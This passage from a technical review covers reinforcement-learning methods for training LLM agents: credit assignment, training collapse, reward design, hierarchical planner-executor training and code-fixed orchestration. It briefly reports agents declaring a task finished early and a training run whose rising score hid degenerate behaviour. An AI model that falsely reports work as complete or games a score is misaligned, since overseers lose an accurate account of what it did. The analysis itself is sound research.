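where F is either the standard deviation of those returns or simply 1. The total advantage is A^E + ωA^S, where A^E is GRPO's whole-run advantage and ω is 1 in the experiments.

For example, suppose an agent reaches the same page of search results in two WebShop runs. In one run, it opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In the other, it goes to the next page and never finds the product. If γ is 0.9 and the purchase gives a reward of 1, the three actions taken from the shared page have returns of 0.729, 0.9 and 0. With F = 1, their step advantages are +0.19 for opening the wrong item, +0.36 for opening the right one, and −0.54 for going to the next page. These advantages rank the actions correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered later in that run. With γ = 1,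 it would get as much credit as opening the right one.

The table shows Feng and colleagues' success rates as percentages, averaged over three random seeds, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct prompt, no training | 12.8 | 31.2 | 11.3 | 19.5 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
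| GiGPO, F = standard deviation | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, F = 1 | 86.1 | 90.2 | 67.4 | 75.2 |

GRPO is equivalent to the first version of GiGPO with the step term removed, so comparing those two rows shows the step term's effect. It added 13 to 14 points on ALFWorld and 7 to 8 on WebShop, while lengthening a training cycle of roughly six minutes by only about half a second. Removing the whole-run term instead lowered success substantially on every task.

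GiGPO depends on states that repeat. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states repeated. In the invoice repair, the state includes every edit so far, so two runs would rarely reach the same state after the first few changes. Without matching states, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. *RTPO* (2026) creates matches by generating alternative continuations at each turn, and reports better results than GRPO.

Segment-level methods divide a run into segments and give each its own credit. Chen and colleagues describe one such method, Segment Policy Optimization, based on the premise that a whole run is too coarse a unit for credit and a single token too fine. In the invoice repair, the fifteen actions that reproduce the fault could share one advantage, and the edits could share another. If the segments match a planner's subgoals, the trainer can also credit the planner and the executor separately.

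A process reward model scores each step directly. The best-known evidence for this approach comes from mathematics. Chen and colleagues recount that scoring every reasoning step worked significantly better than scoring only the final answer, but required 800,000 human labels. Trainers can label a step without human annotators by continuing the run from that step several times and counting how many attempts succeed. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that these labels are often worse than human ones.

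Using a language model as the judge is also cheap, but current models are unreliable at it. Fan and colleagues found that the models call too many steps correct and have trouble telling harmless exploration from error. Labels from three strong models, including GPT-5.2, agreed with the experts' final labels in 66.9% to 72.1% of cases, while pairs of experts agreed in 89.1%.

Bad step scores can be worse than none. *What Broke & Why* reports that naive rewards for every turn lowered a tool-calling agent's performance by up to 14 percentage points because the rewards didn't match the quality of its actions.

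### Training that collapses

Reward training can also fail after it has begun to work. In the *RAGEN* experiments, agents improved steadily on WebShop, but on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and a simple gambling task, success rose and then collapsed, earlier under GRPO than under PPO. The agents' reasoning was varied early in training but later repeated the same phrases, a pattern Wang and colleagues call the Echo Trap. The model trains on its own output, so a phrase that happens to precede a reward becomes more common in the next batch.

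When PPO trained an agent to cross a slippery grid called FrozenLake, the spread of rewards among runs from the same start fell sharply at step 40. This was an early warning of the collapse in average reward at step 90. Training only on the half of tasks with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse in that setting. Keeping three quarters of the tasks delayed it from step 100 to step 140.

Another *RAGEN* result weakens part of the case for reward training. On Sokoban, the model's thoughts shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, and agents trained without thoughts did about as well as those trained with them (20.7% success against 21.5%). Rewarding success does not by itself teach a model to reason or plan if a shallow strategy earns as much reward.

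A year later, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, identified a less visible failure. Trainers commonly monitor entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, but it can stay high even when the model's reasoning no longer depends on the task. To detect this, the researchers calculated which task in the batch made each passage of reasoning most probable. When the reasoning had become generic, the correct task came first no more often than it would by chance. This measure fell before the success rate did. Its correlation with final success was only 0.39, but entropy's was slightly negative.

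Their explanation again involves groups whose runs all earn similar rewards. For a task x, the part of the update that comes from rewards cannot exceed C·√Var(R | x), where Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards across runs and C is a constant, so it is zero when all runs score the same. Many trainers also add terms that keep the policy near its starting point or keep its output varied, and these terms don't shrink when the rewards are equal. With such terms, a group of eight failed runs still changes the model, but in a direction unrelated to the task.

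The 2026 experiments therefore trained only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised peak success from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. With GRPO, it helped on Sokoban but lowered success on FrozenLake from 70.9% to 67.9%. The advantage disappeared when FrozenLake was very random, presumably because the variation in rewards was then due to luck.

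*Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes some training collapses to control tokens becoming far too likely, which disrupts the structure of tool calls. Alternating reward training with imitation made training more stable. But *T²PO* (2026) shows that leading methods can still become unstable when only the random seed changes.

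A rising score can hide worsening behavior. In one software-engineering experiment in *EvoTrainer* (2026), an agent's validation score rose from 29.7% to 33.3% while its average run grew from about 36 turns to 76. Degenerate runs, such as those that passed 60 turns without earning any reward for correctness, rose from 23 to 194. The developers rejected that version.

### How detailed the reward should be

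Wu and colleagues tested whether partial credit helps by comparing four rewards, keeping the training data, base models and other settings the same. The first, a detailed reward, gives credit for each constraint an itinerary satisfies. The second gives credit only for satisfying all the commonsense rules or all the explicit requirements, with a bonus for satisfying both sets. The third counts only complete success. The fourth starts with the detailed reward and moves to complete success during training. All four assign a single score to the finished run, so none identifies which steps were good. The table gives success rates on 1,000 TravelPlanner test tasks, as percentages.

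| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Detailed | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Credit by category | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Complete success only | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Detailed, then complete success | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need staged rewards, that the largest does best with the detailed reward, and that rewarding only complete success is insufficient. The evidence for the last claim is thin, because rewarding only complete success came second at two of the three model sizes, within two points of the best reward. They give no error bars, and with 1,000 test tasks each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points before counting variation between training runs. The 5.8-point gap between the detailed and staged rewards at 7B is more convincing. Every reward, however, produced a large gain over imitation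 alone.

Training on the detailed reward lowered performance outside travel planning. On seven sets of questions that required searching Wikipedia, the 7B model averaged 41.9% after imitation and 36.7% after training on the detailed reward. It averaged 42.9% when the reward gave credit by category instead. A designer who wants a general agent might therefore choose the category reward despite its slightly lower TravelPlanner score.

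The best algorithm also changed with model size. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with identical rewards, scored 36.9% to GRPO's 30.1% at 1.5B, but 58.4% to GRPO's 62.8% at 7B. Wu and colleagues did not test larger models, so either pattern may not continue beyond 7B.

Laboratories publish little detail about how they train frontier agents, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their survey under-represents unpublished industrial work. Some open projects now train larger models. *Tev* (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter model, trained in 1,170 task environments with a reward for progress at each step, matched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the computing and mathematics tasks of the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The comparison is the developers' own. It uses pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so it doesn't show that the smaller model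 succeeds as consistently.

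## Training the planner and the executor together

A planner that trains alongside its executor can drop subgoals the executor can't reach yet and return to them once the executor improves. Joint training also lets the trainer assign credit to each role separately.

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), published at ICML, is the most fully developed method for training the planner and the executor together. It uses one model for both roles.

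### Three decisions at every turn

At each turn the model writes a decision to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. If it keeps the subgoal, it copies the old text word for word. The plan never contains more than the current subgoal. Each token a language model writes depends on the tokens before it, so the action depends on the subgoal without a separate mechanism to connect them.

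Write s_t for the state, g_t for the subgoal and a_t for the action, and let q_t be 1 for "switch" and 0 for "keep". The probability of the model's choices over a run of T turns is the product, over all turns, of

π(q_t | s_t, g_{t−1}) · π(g_t | s_t)^{q_t} · π(a_t | s_t, g_t).

The exponent removes the middle factor whenever the model keeps its subgoal. The three factors are the parts of an option: a stopping rule, a policy over options, and a policy within the option. The main difference from earlier methods is that the subgoals are free text instead of choices from a fixed set.

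Each factor has its own advantage, where G_t is the return from turn t:

- switching: A^switch = E[G_t | s_t, g_{t−1}, q_t] − E[G_t | s_t, g_{t−1}]
- choosing a subgoal: A^high = E[G_t | s_t, q_t = 1, g_t] − E[G_t | s_t, q_t = 1]
- acting: A^low = E[G_t | s_t, g_t, a_t] − E[G_t | s_t, g_t]

The update assigns separate advantages to the keep-or-switch decision, the subgoal text and the action text. It assigns none to copied subgoal text, because the model made no choice there.

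### Hierarchical advantage estimation

PPO usually estimates advantages from the critic's errors. The error at turn t is δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is the turn's reward, so δ_t measures how much better the turn went than the critic predicted. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from turn t to the end of the run, weighting the error i turns later by (γλ)^i. When λ is 0, the estimate relies on the critic's prediction at the next turn, and when λ is 1, it relies on the rewards actually received through the end of the run.

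HiPER's version, hierarchical advantage estimation, needs two predictions of expected return: V^high(s) for when the model is about to choose a new subgoal, and V^low(s, g) for while it pursues subgoal g. One critic network with two outputs makes both predictions, and peak memory per GPU is about 0.8% higher than with ordinary PPO.

Suppose subgoal g_k is active from turn b_k until the turn before b_{k+1}. The advantage of an action in that segment is

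A^low_t = Σ (γλ)^{ℓ−t} δ_ℓ, with ℓ running from t to b_{k+1} − 1,

δ_ℓ = r_ℓ + γV_next − V^low(s_ℓ, g_k).

Before the segment's last turn, V_next is V^low(s_{ℓ+1}, g_k). On the last turn, it is V^high(s_{b_{k+1}}), the prediction for an agent about to choose its next subgoal. The sum stops at the end of the segment, so events after the segment affect an action's credit only through that prediction.

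For the choice of subgoal, the estimator treats a whole segment as one long step. If segment k lasts n_k turns and earns a discounted reward R_k, its error is

Δ_k = R_k + γ^{n_k} V^high(s_{b_{k+1}}) − V^high(s_{b_k}),

and the subgoal's advantage is Δ_k + γ^{n_k}λΔ_{k+1} + …, continuing to the end of the run. For the switching decision, β_t is the model's probability of switching, and the advantage is

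A^switch_t = (q_t − β_t) · (V^high(s_t) − V^low(s_t, g_{t−1})).

### A run of six turns

Suppose the invoice agent reproduces the double tax over turns 1 to 3. At turn 4 it switches to "correct the discount routine". After turn 6 the tests still fail, and the run ends with a reward of 0. Let γ and λ both be 1, and let V^high be 0.40 at the start and 0.70 at turn 4, when the agent has a failing test to work from. The table gives invented predictions from a flat critic, V(s), and HiPER's critic, V^low, followed by the credit each method assigns to the action. The GRPO column assumes two of the eight attempts in the group succeeded.

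| Turn | Subgoal | V(s) | V^low(s, g) | GRPO | Flat PPO | HiPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reproduce | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.58 | −0.40 | +0.25 |
| 2 | reproduce | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.50 | +0.20 |
| 3 | reproduce | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.58 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
| 4 | correct | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.58 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| 5 | correct | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 6 | correct | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.58 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

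Both flat methods discourage the three actions that produced a good test. Flat PPO even penalises turn 3 more than turn 1, because the expected reward was higher by then and the final failure fell further short of it. HiPER evaluates the first three actions against 0.70, the value of the position they led to, and so encourages them.

The choice of subgoal has no such protection, because its sum extends to the end of the run. The first subgoal gets −0.40 and the second −0.70, even though the critic's figures put the first slightly above average, with an advantage of 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05. The estimates should average out to the right value over many runs, but any single one can be badly wrong. Lowering λ to 0.95, the setting in the experiments, only changes −0.40 to −0.365.

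For the switch at turn 4, suppose keeping the finished subgoal would have had a value of 0.50 and the model switches 60% of the time in that state. The advantage of switching is then (1 − 0.6) × (0.70 − 0.50), or +0.08.

The credit for the first three actions depends heavily on the critic's prediction of 0.70 at turn 4. If the critic hadn't yet learned that a failing test helps and predicted 0.40 instead, those actions would get −0.05, −0.10 and −0.20. A flat critic could also give them positive credit if λ were 0, but that credit would then depend on the critic's predictions at every turn, not just at the boundary between subgoals.

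### What the theorems assume

Peng and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that the average update points in the direction that most increases expected reward. The proof requires λ = 1 at both levels and an exact critic. The experiments used λ = 0.95 and a learned critic, which both introduce bias that the theorem doesn't bound.

By a separate theorem, which also assumes λ = 1 and exact predictions, the variance of A^low is no greater than that of flat GAE on the same runs. Using V^high at the boundary removes chance variation from later segments, so the credit for writing a good test no longer depends on whether the fix worked. Including the subgoal in the baseline also removes variation from following a better or worse subgoal. The theorem covers only actions, and nothing comparable holds for the choice of subgoals, which received the noisiest credit in the example.

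The proofs also assume that s_t contains everything relevant to the future. In the experiments, the prompt contained the current observation but only the most recent of the earlier ones.

### How much comes from the prompt

With Qwen2.5-7B, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop purchases, averaged over three random seeds. It beat GiGPO, the strongest flat method in the comparison, by 6.6 and 8.1 points, though GiGPO's figures come from its own paper. The lead was largest on ALFWorld tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, where HiPER succeeded on 95.5% and GiGPO on 79.2%. HiPER also learned faster than PPO and GRPO, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while they took about 140.

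HiPER used a new prompt as well as a new way of assigning credit, so these scores combine the effects of both. Peng and colleagues therefore also trained the flat methods, which had used a ReAct prompt, with HiPER's plan-execute prompt, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Training | ReAct prompt | Plan-execute prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 2.9 |
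| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

Each row compares the prompts under the same training method. The untrained model did worse with the plan-execute prompt, possibly because it had trouble following the format. After training, the same prompt raised the score by 13.1 points with PPO and 4.4 with GiGPO. So a small model has to learn to use a subgoal stated at every turn, and anyone who tested the prompt only on untrained models would have rejected it.

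GRPO gained nothing from the prompt. Unlike PPO and GiGPO, it gives every turn in a trajectory the same credit. The prompt may therefore help only when the training method can give good turns more credit than bad ones, though this is a guess based on three methods.

Besides the subgoal, the prompts differ in that the ReAct prompt requires free reasoning before each action, while the plan-execute prompt leaves no room for it. Some of PPO's gain might therefore come from dropping the reasoning, which gave the Sokoban agents in *RAGEN* little benefit.

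The right-hand column compares the training methods with the prompt held fixed. HiPER led GiGPO by 4.2 points, about half of its 8.6-point lead in the original comparison. GiGPO's results varied by 3.6 points between seeds, so with three seeds the remaining lead is suggestive but not conclusive. GiGPO did slightly better than HiPER on the two-object tasks (92.9% against 91.3%), which were expected to benefit most from hierarchical credit. HiPER's lead came mainly from tasks that involved cooling objects, heating them, or examining them under a lamp.

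PPO is the closer comparison because it also uses a learned critic, and HiPER scored 14.0 points higher. But HiPER's reward included a small penalty for every turn on which the model kept its subgoal, to discourage it from holding one subgoal for a whole run. Without that penalty, HiPER scored 76.6%, below PPO's 81.3% with the same prompt. With penalties between 0.1 and 0.5, it scored 90.9% to 95.3%. Peng and colleagues call the method fairly robust to the size of the penalty, which is true only if the penalty is above zero.

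The penalty rewards speed as well as switching. A success earns 10, and at the best setting each turn without a switch subtracts 0.3, so a ten-turn success with three switches loses 2.1. A shorter run with the same number of switches loses less. Nobody has tried the same penalty with flat PPO, so it is unclear how much of the 14 points comes from hierarchical advantage estimation.

The critic's size also matters. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter critic with a 0.5-billion one lowered overall success from 95.3% to 87.5% and success on two-object tasks from 91.3% to 39.3%. Peng and colleagues conclude that a moderately smaller critic remains competitive. That seems right for their 7-billion-parameter model, which lost only 1.3 points with a 1.5-billion critic, but not for their smaller model.

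### Alternating between the two roles

*HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains the planner and executor in turn. The planner writes a complete list of subgoals, called a blueprint, before the first action. HiMAC therefore can't revise its plan halfway, whereas HiPER can change its subgoal at any turn. The executor works through the list and emits a special token to signal that a subgoal is finished. If the executor exceeds its step limit, the harness stops the run and penalises it.

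Each training iteration has two phases, and neither needs a critic. In the planning phase, the model writes a group of blueprints for one task, and the executor attempts each of them once, always taking its most probable action. The trainer compares the results using GRPO's formula and updates the probability of the blueprint text only. In the execution phase, the trainer takes the best blueprint from that group, has the executor attempt it several times, and updates the probability of the action text only. These attempts all share a plan, so differences in their scores reflect execution. However, both phases update the same weights, so training the planner can still alter the executor.

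In the first setting, the comparison within a group isolates the plan more cleanly than HiPER's critic does, but it costs extra runs. Jin and colleagues used the same base models and test environments as Peng and colleagues, with these success rates in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, better version | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
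| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |
| HiMAC | 89.9 | 92.1 | 83.4 | 84.1 |

HiPER is about five points ahead of HiMAC on ALFWorld. The freedom to change subgoals may help because the agent doesn't know at the start where the objects are. On WebShop, the two methods are level when using the larger model. HiMAC is twelve points ahead with the smaller one, although HiPER's result in that setting varied by nine points between seeds.

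The training budgets weren't equal, so the table doesn't show which design is better. HiPER was trained for 150 epochs, following GiGPO. Jin and colleagues show an ALFWorld blueprint from iteration 239, and each of their iterations includes two groups of runs.

### Learning from recorded runs

HiPER and HiMAC learn from fresh attempts. GLIDER, described in *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), learns mostly from a fixed set of recorded runs, which saves time when each attempt is slow. One model acts as both planner and executor, and a short prompt sets its role. The model first learns to imitate demonstrations at both levels. Offline reinforcement learning then trains it on recorded decisions with known rewards, after which it can train further on fresh attempts.

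In GLIDER, the planner receives whatever reward the environment gave while its subgoal was active, and the executor receives 1 for completing the subgoal and 0 otherwise. In the six-turn example, the executor would receive its 1 at turn 3 whatever happened afterwards, without needing a critic to predict that the test would be useful. But it would also receive 1 for completing a useless subgoal, whereas HiPER's executor gets credit only if the critic predicts that the final result will improve.

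*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design with STEP-HRL, which addresses the growing context. It adds a third role that writes a short progress note after every action, based on the previous note, the subgoal, the action and its result. The executor receives only the subgoal, the latest note and the current observation. The planner receives the task, the completed subgoals, the final note from the most recent subgoal and the current observation. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to boil water and found the stove broken. The note recorded this, and the planner's next subgoal was to carry the pot to the foundry.

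Training then uses single steps in place of whole histories. After imitation, the trainer maximises the average of

exp(A(s, u)/β) · log π(u | s)

over the recorded decisions, where u is a subgoal, an action or a note. Here β is a constant that sets how sharply the weights differ. With β = 1, a decision with an advantage of +1 has a weight of 2.7 and one with −1 has a weight of 0.37. The model therefore imitates good decisions more strongly than bad ones, but it still imitates the bad ones a little.

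Zhen and colleagues report that, with Llama-3-8B, STEP-HRL succeeded on 97.8% of tasks in ALFWorld's new rooms and GLIDER on 75.4%. On new ScienceWorld variations, STEP-HRL scored 77.8 and GLIDER 68.3. A 1-billion-parameter Llama reached 89.6% on ALFWorld with STEP-HRL. It isn't clear how much of STEP-HRL's performance comes from reinforcement learning, since Zhen and colleagues also report that its imitation stage alone beat the earlier methods. The imitation data came from expert runs that another model, DeepSeek, had labelled with subgoals and progress notes. HiPER had no such labels and started from a different base model, so its nearly identical ALFWorld score doesn't show that it is as good a method as STEP-HRL.

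The notes make STEP-HRL slower at first. On an ALFWorld task, its first step took 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary agent. By step 40, the ordinary agent's longer history had slowed it to 1.9 seconds per step, while STEP-HRL took 1.6. The two were equally fast at around step 20, but most successful ALFWorld runs finish before then.

The earlier system *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) is also called hierarchical, but its two levels are the whole message and the single token. A critic learns the value of complete messages, such as a search command, and can reuse data from old runs. The model then learns to write, token by token, messages that the critic scores highly. Zhou and colleagues claimed that this needed about a hundredth as much data as methods such as PPO, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. ArCHer has no subgoals, so nothing at its upper level lasts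 longer than one turn. However, it established the idea of training the lower level on a value learned at the level above, which HiPER applies one level higher.

### Problems that come with two levels

When the planner and the executor learn at the same time, each changes the other's task. Suppose the invoice executor cannot yet write a failing test when the planner first assigns that subgoal. The runs fail, so the planner stops assigning it, and the executor never gets the practice that would have made the subgoal worthwhile. The executor's task also changes whenever the planner words its subgoals differently or chooses different ones.

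Only HiMAC directly compares updating both levels in the same step with alternating between them. Updating them together lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 92.1% to 85.3% on ALFWorld and from 84.1% to 74.8% on WebShop. Both results were still better than flat GRPO's 77.6% and 66.1%. Jin and colleagues attribute the drop to each level having to adapt while the other is changing, but they didn't measure how much either level's behaviour changed. HiPER updates everything together and scores higher than HiMAC on ALFWorld, so alternation seems to help HiMAC's critic-free method but isn't a general requirement.

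Subgoals can also be too vague to check. Hu and colleagues say that completion is easy to read from the environment's observations, giving the example of reaching the kitchen. But a subgoal such as "locate the line responsible" has no such signal. Zhen and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that labelling is hard where the boundaries between subgoals are ambiguous and that their executor may stop too early or too late. Stopping at the wrong time would also corrupt the critic's training data. Neither group reports how often these problems occur.

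HiPER's published runs show the same looseness. One agent set itself the subgoal "find and cool a cup", then switched to another subgoal after picking the cup up but before cooling it. On WebShop, an agent used nearly the whole shopping request as its subgoal, although the prompt forbids this. Both agents carried on sensibly, but their subgoals didn't divide the task at points that a program could check. The closest thing to a measurement again comes from HiMAC, where letting the executor declare a subgoal finished raised scores by 3.9 points on ALFWorld and 4.3 on WebShop, compared with giving each subgoal a fixed number of steps. This shows that flexible timing helps, but not how often the declarations were correct.

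Training can also push the model towards never switching subgoals or switching at every turn. If HiPER's model never switches, the whole run is one segment, the subgoal is just a fixed sentence in the prompt, and credit for actions is computed by ordinary GAE. If it switches at every turn, each segment is one action long, and that action's credit depends entirely on the critic's next prediction. In HiPER's training runs, switching became more frequent at first and then settled, with subgoals lasting several turns. Success dropped to 76.6% without the penalty on keeping a subgoal, which suggests that the model is at risk of never switching. But Peng and colleagues give only success rates for that experiment, so the link to switching is an inference.

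### Beyond household tasks and shopping

None of these results comes from a task as long as the invoice repair. The HiPER and HiMAC experiments limited WebShop runs to 15 steps. HiPER allowed 50 steps on ALFWorld, where STEP-HRL's successful runs averaged about 15. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiMAC scored 87.5% on a visual version of Sokoban, compared with 83.9% for GRPO, but again within 15 steps. Several methods now exceed 90% on ALFWorld, which leaves little room to detect further improvement.

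ALFWorld also makes the hierarchy easy to learn. Most of its tasks divide into finding an object, changing it and putting it somewhere, and HiPER's prompt lists every permitted action. ScienceWorld is less regular, and STEP-HRL's average there combines very different task scores. It scored 100 on finding an animal but 43.4 on growing fruit, where no run fully succeeded.

The largest model in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters. A larger model may keep track of its subgoals without being told to write them down, in which case the prompt would add less than it did for PPO. No one has tested joint training on software repair or measured whether it makes an agent succeed on the same task every time.

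## The case for fixing the sequence of steps in code

Code can make one part of a long task consistent without any training. If a script runs the test suite after every patch, the agent can't skip that step. Asking a model to decide whether to run the tests would only add cost and a chance of error. Advocates of deterministic orchestration apply the same reasoning to every loop, branch and stopping condition with a known right answer.

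### A job for a three-line loop

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) divides an agent's work into two kinds. Looping, branching, ordering steps and handling errors must happen exactly as specified. Summarising a text, writing code and judging a result have no single right output, so they need a model. Qi and colleagues call it a category error to give the first kind of work to a system that samples its output from a probability distribution.

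Consider a task that involves fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. In a ReAct loop, the model chooses after every result which page to fetch next and when to start the report. In the example, it fetches the first page twice, misses the fifth, or stops too soon. A three-line loop in code visits each page once and calls the model only for the writing.

This is a diagram, not an experiment, and a current model would probably get eight pages right. But although a better model is less likely to make a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake still grows with the number of steps. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes the same problem in Claude Code, its coding agent. On complex tasks with many parts, the model sometimes declares the job finished early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review.

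The same reasoning applies to rules about order. One of Qi and colleagues' agents worked from a long list of rules for adding a feature to a program, including "run the linter before any commit" (a linter checks code for common mistakes). They report that models tend to stop following procedural rules like this one before they stop following naming rules, because procedural rules require keeping track of which stage the work has reached. A sequence fixed in code can ensure that the linter runs before every commit. But a harness could also block any commit that the linter hasn't checked and let the model choose the order of the other steps. So this argument supports checks in code more than it supports a fixed sequence.

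Fixed control also shortens the context. When a program runs the loop, it keeps track of the current step, so the model doesn't have to reread its history to work out where it is. In Qi and colleagues' design, the context for each model call contains the chain of calls that led to it and a short summary of each finished call at those levels. Suppose the repair script has the model read eight files in eight separate calls. During the fifth call, the context contains the bug report, the instructions for this stage and four summaries, but not the text of the first four files. Qi and colleagues say that context length therefore depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on the number of steps. That is slightly too strong, since a loop over 500 files would leave 500 summaries at the level of the function that called it.

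Qi and colleagues would let different runs follow different paths. The program can ask the model which stage should come next and branch on the answer, as long as a programmer has written the options. In a search for security flaws, the program sets the maximum number of steps and the stopping checks, and the model picks each step. They concede that research or brainstorming with no known stages may go better with the model in control.

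### The results on OSWorld

Qi and colleagues tested one agent of this kind on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a real computer desktop. The agent targets three of the benchmark's domains. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| System | Step limit | Chrome | Several applications | Operating system | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 93.5 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 86.8 |
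| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 78.5 | 60.2 | 91.7 | 72.1 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 78.3 | 62.9 | 95.8 | 80.4 |

The overall scores in the last column aren't directly comparable. Any weighting of the three domains that gives LLM-as-Code 86.8 would give Holo3, the best earlier system, between 71 and 74, so Holo3's 80.4 probably includes domains that LLM-as-Code didn't attempt. On the three shared domains, LLM-as-Code therefore leads by more than the difference between the overall scores.

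The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 is the most useful because both agents use the same model, and the coded agent scored 8 to 20 points higher. But the baseline scores come from a public leaderboard. For a controlled test, Qi and colleagues would have needed to run their own agent with the same tools and prompts but let the model control the loop, which they didn't do. Their programmers also wrote the agent for these particular domains. The gain could come from the fixed control flow, better tools, or the programmers' knowledge of the tasks. Experiments on COBOL programs and on TravelPlanner compare the two kinds of control more directly.

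### Anthropic's changing advice

Anthropic made an early and much milder version of this case in December 2024. It advised builders to start with the simplest solution, and said that a single model call with retrieved documents and a few examples is enough for many applications. It warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. For tasks that divide cleanly into fixed parts, it suggested a chain of model calls with checks in code ("gates") between them. The advice drew on work with dozens of teams, but Anthropic gave no measurements.

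Anthropic's later advice is less favourable to fixed sequences. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) tells builders to try the whole pipeline as a single agent first, with the steps written in the prompt, and to split it up only if the agent can't handle it reliably. An engineer's account of a harness for building whole applications, published by Anthropic in March 2026, warns that every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated. With Claude Opus 4.5, the harness made the model build one feature at a time. The engineer removed that structure for Opus 4.6, which could keep the work coherent without it, but kept the planner and the separate evaluator. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* also tells builders to ask what their harness can stop doing.

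This is a good argument against code that compensates for a weak model, but it is less convincing against a line of code that runs the tests after each patch, because a better model would not make that line less reliable.

Anthropic has since combined the two approaches in dynamic workflows, a feature of Claude Code in which the model writes a script for the task and ordinary software executes it. According to the documentation, the script holds the loop, the branches and the intermediate results, and only the final answer enters the main conversation. The software blocks calls to the clock and to random numbers so that a restarted script makes the same model calls again. Users can save and reuse scripts. The model writes a new one for each task because a fixed workflow has to handle every edge case and therefore tends to be generic.

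Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that a developer used dynamic workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The port took eleven days, produced about 750,000 lines of code and passed 99.8% of the existing tests, but it was not yet in production. Nobody attempted the same port without the scripts. Anthropic says workflows can use substantially more tokens than an ordinary session.

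Qi and colleagues criticize separate planners because they can produce a wrong plan that the executor then follows exactly. They would object to a script for the same reason, since it is also sampled from a model. A script that loops over the wrong fifty files will process all fifty. Still, a person can read the script before it runs, which isn't possible when the model makes each decision during the run.

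### A million moves without an error

Fixing the order of steps doesn't stop a model from making mistakes within a step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) addressed those mistakes with a system called MAKER, tested on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so twenty disks take 1,048,575. In earlier experiments in which a single model had to produce the whole list of moves, success fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

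In MAKER, a program loops over the moves and makes separate model calls for each one. Every call receives the current position, the previous move and the method of solution, but not the rest of the history. The method is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't move it. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next step.

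For each move, the program keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. (Here k is a lead in votes, unlike the k in pass^k.) Suppose each answer is right with probability p, where p is above one half, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

P = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead after n wrong votes. Its probability is p^(n+k)·(1 − p)^n. Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^n·(1 − p)^(n+k). The first is always (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, so those are the odds of a correct decision. Over s moves, the chance of making no errors at all is

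P^s = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s).

Without voting, a model that gets 99% of steps right would make about 10,000 errors on the twenty-disk puzzle. With a required lead of three votes, its chance of a perfect run is 34%, and with a lead of four it is 98.9%. For a model that gets 99.9% of steps right, the chance is 35% with a lead of two and 99.9% with a lead of three.

To achieve an overall success probability of t, the program needs a lead of at least

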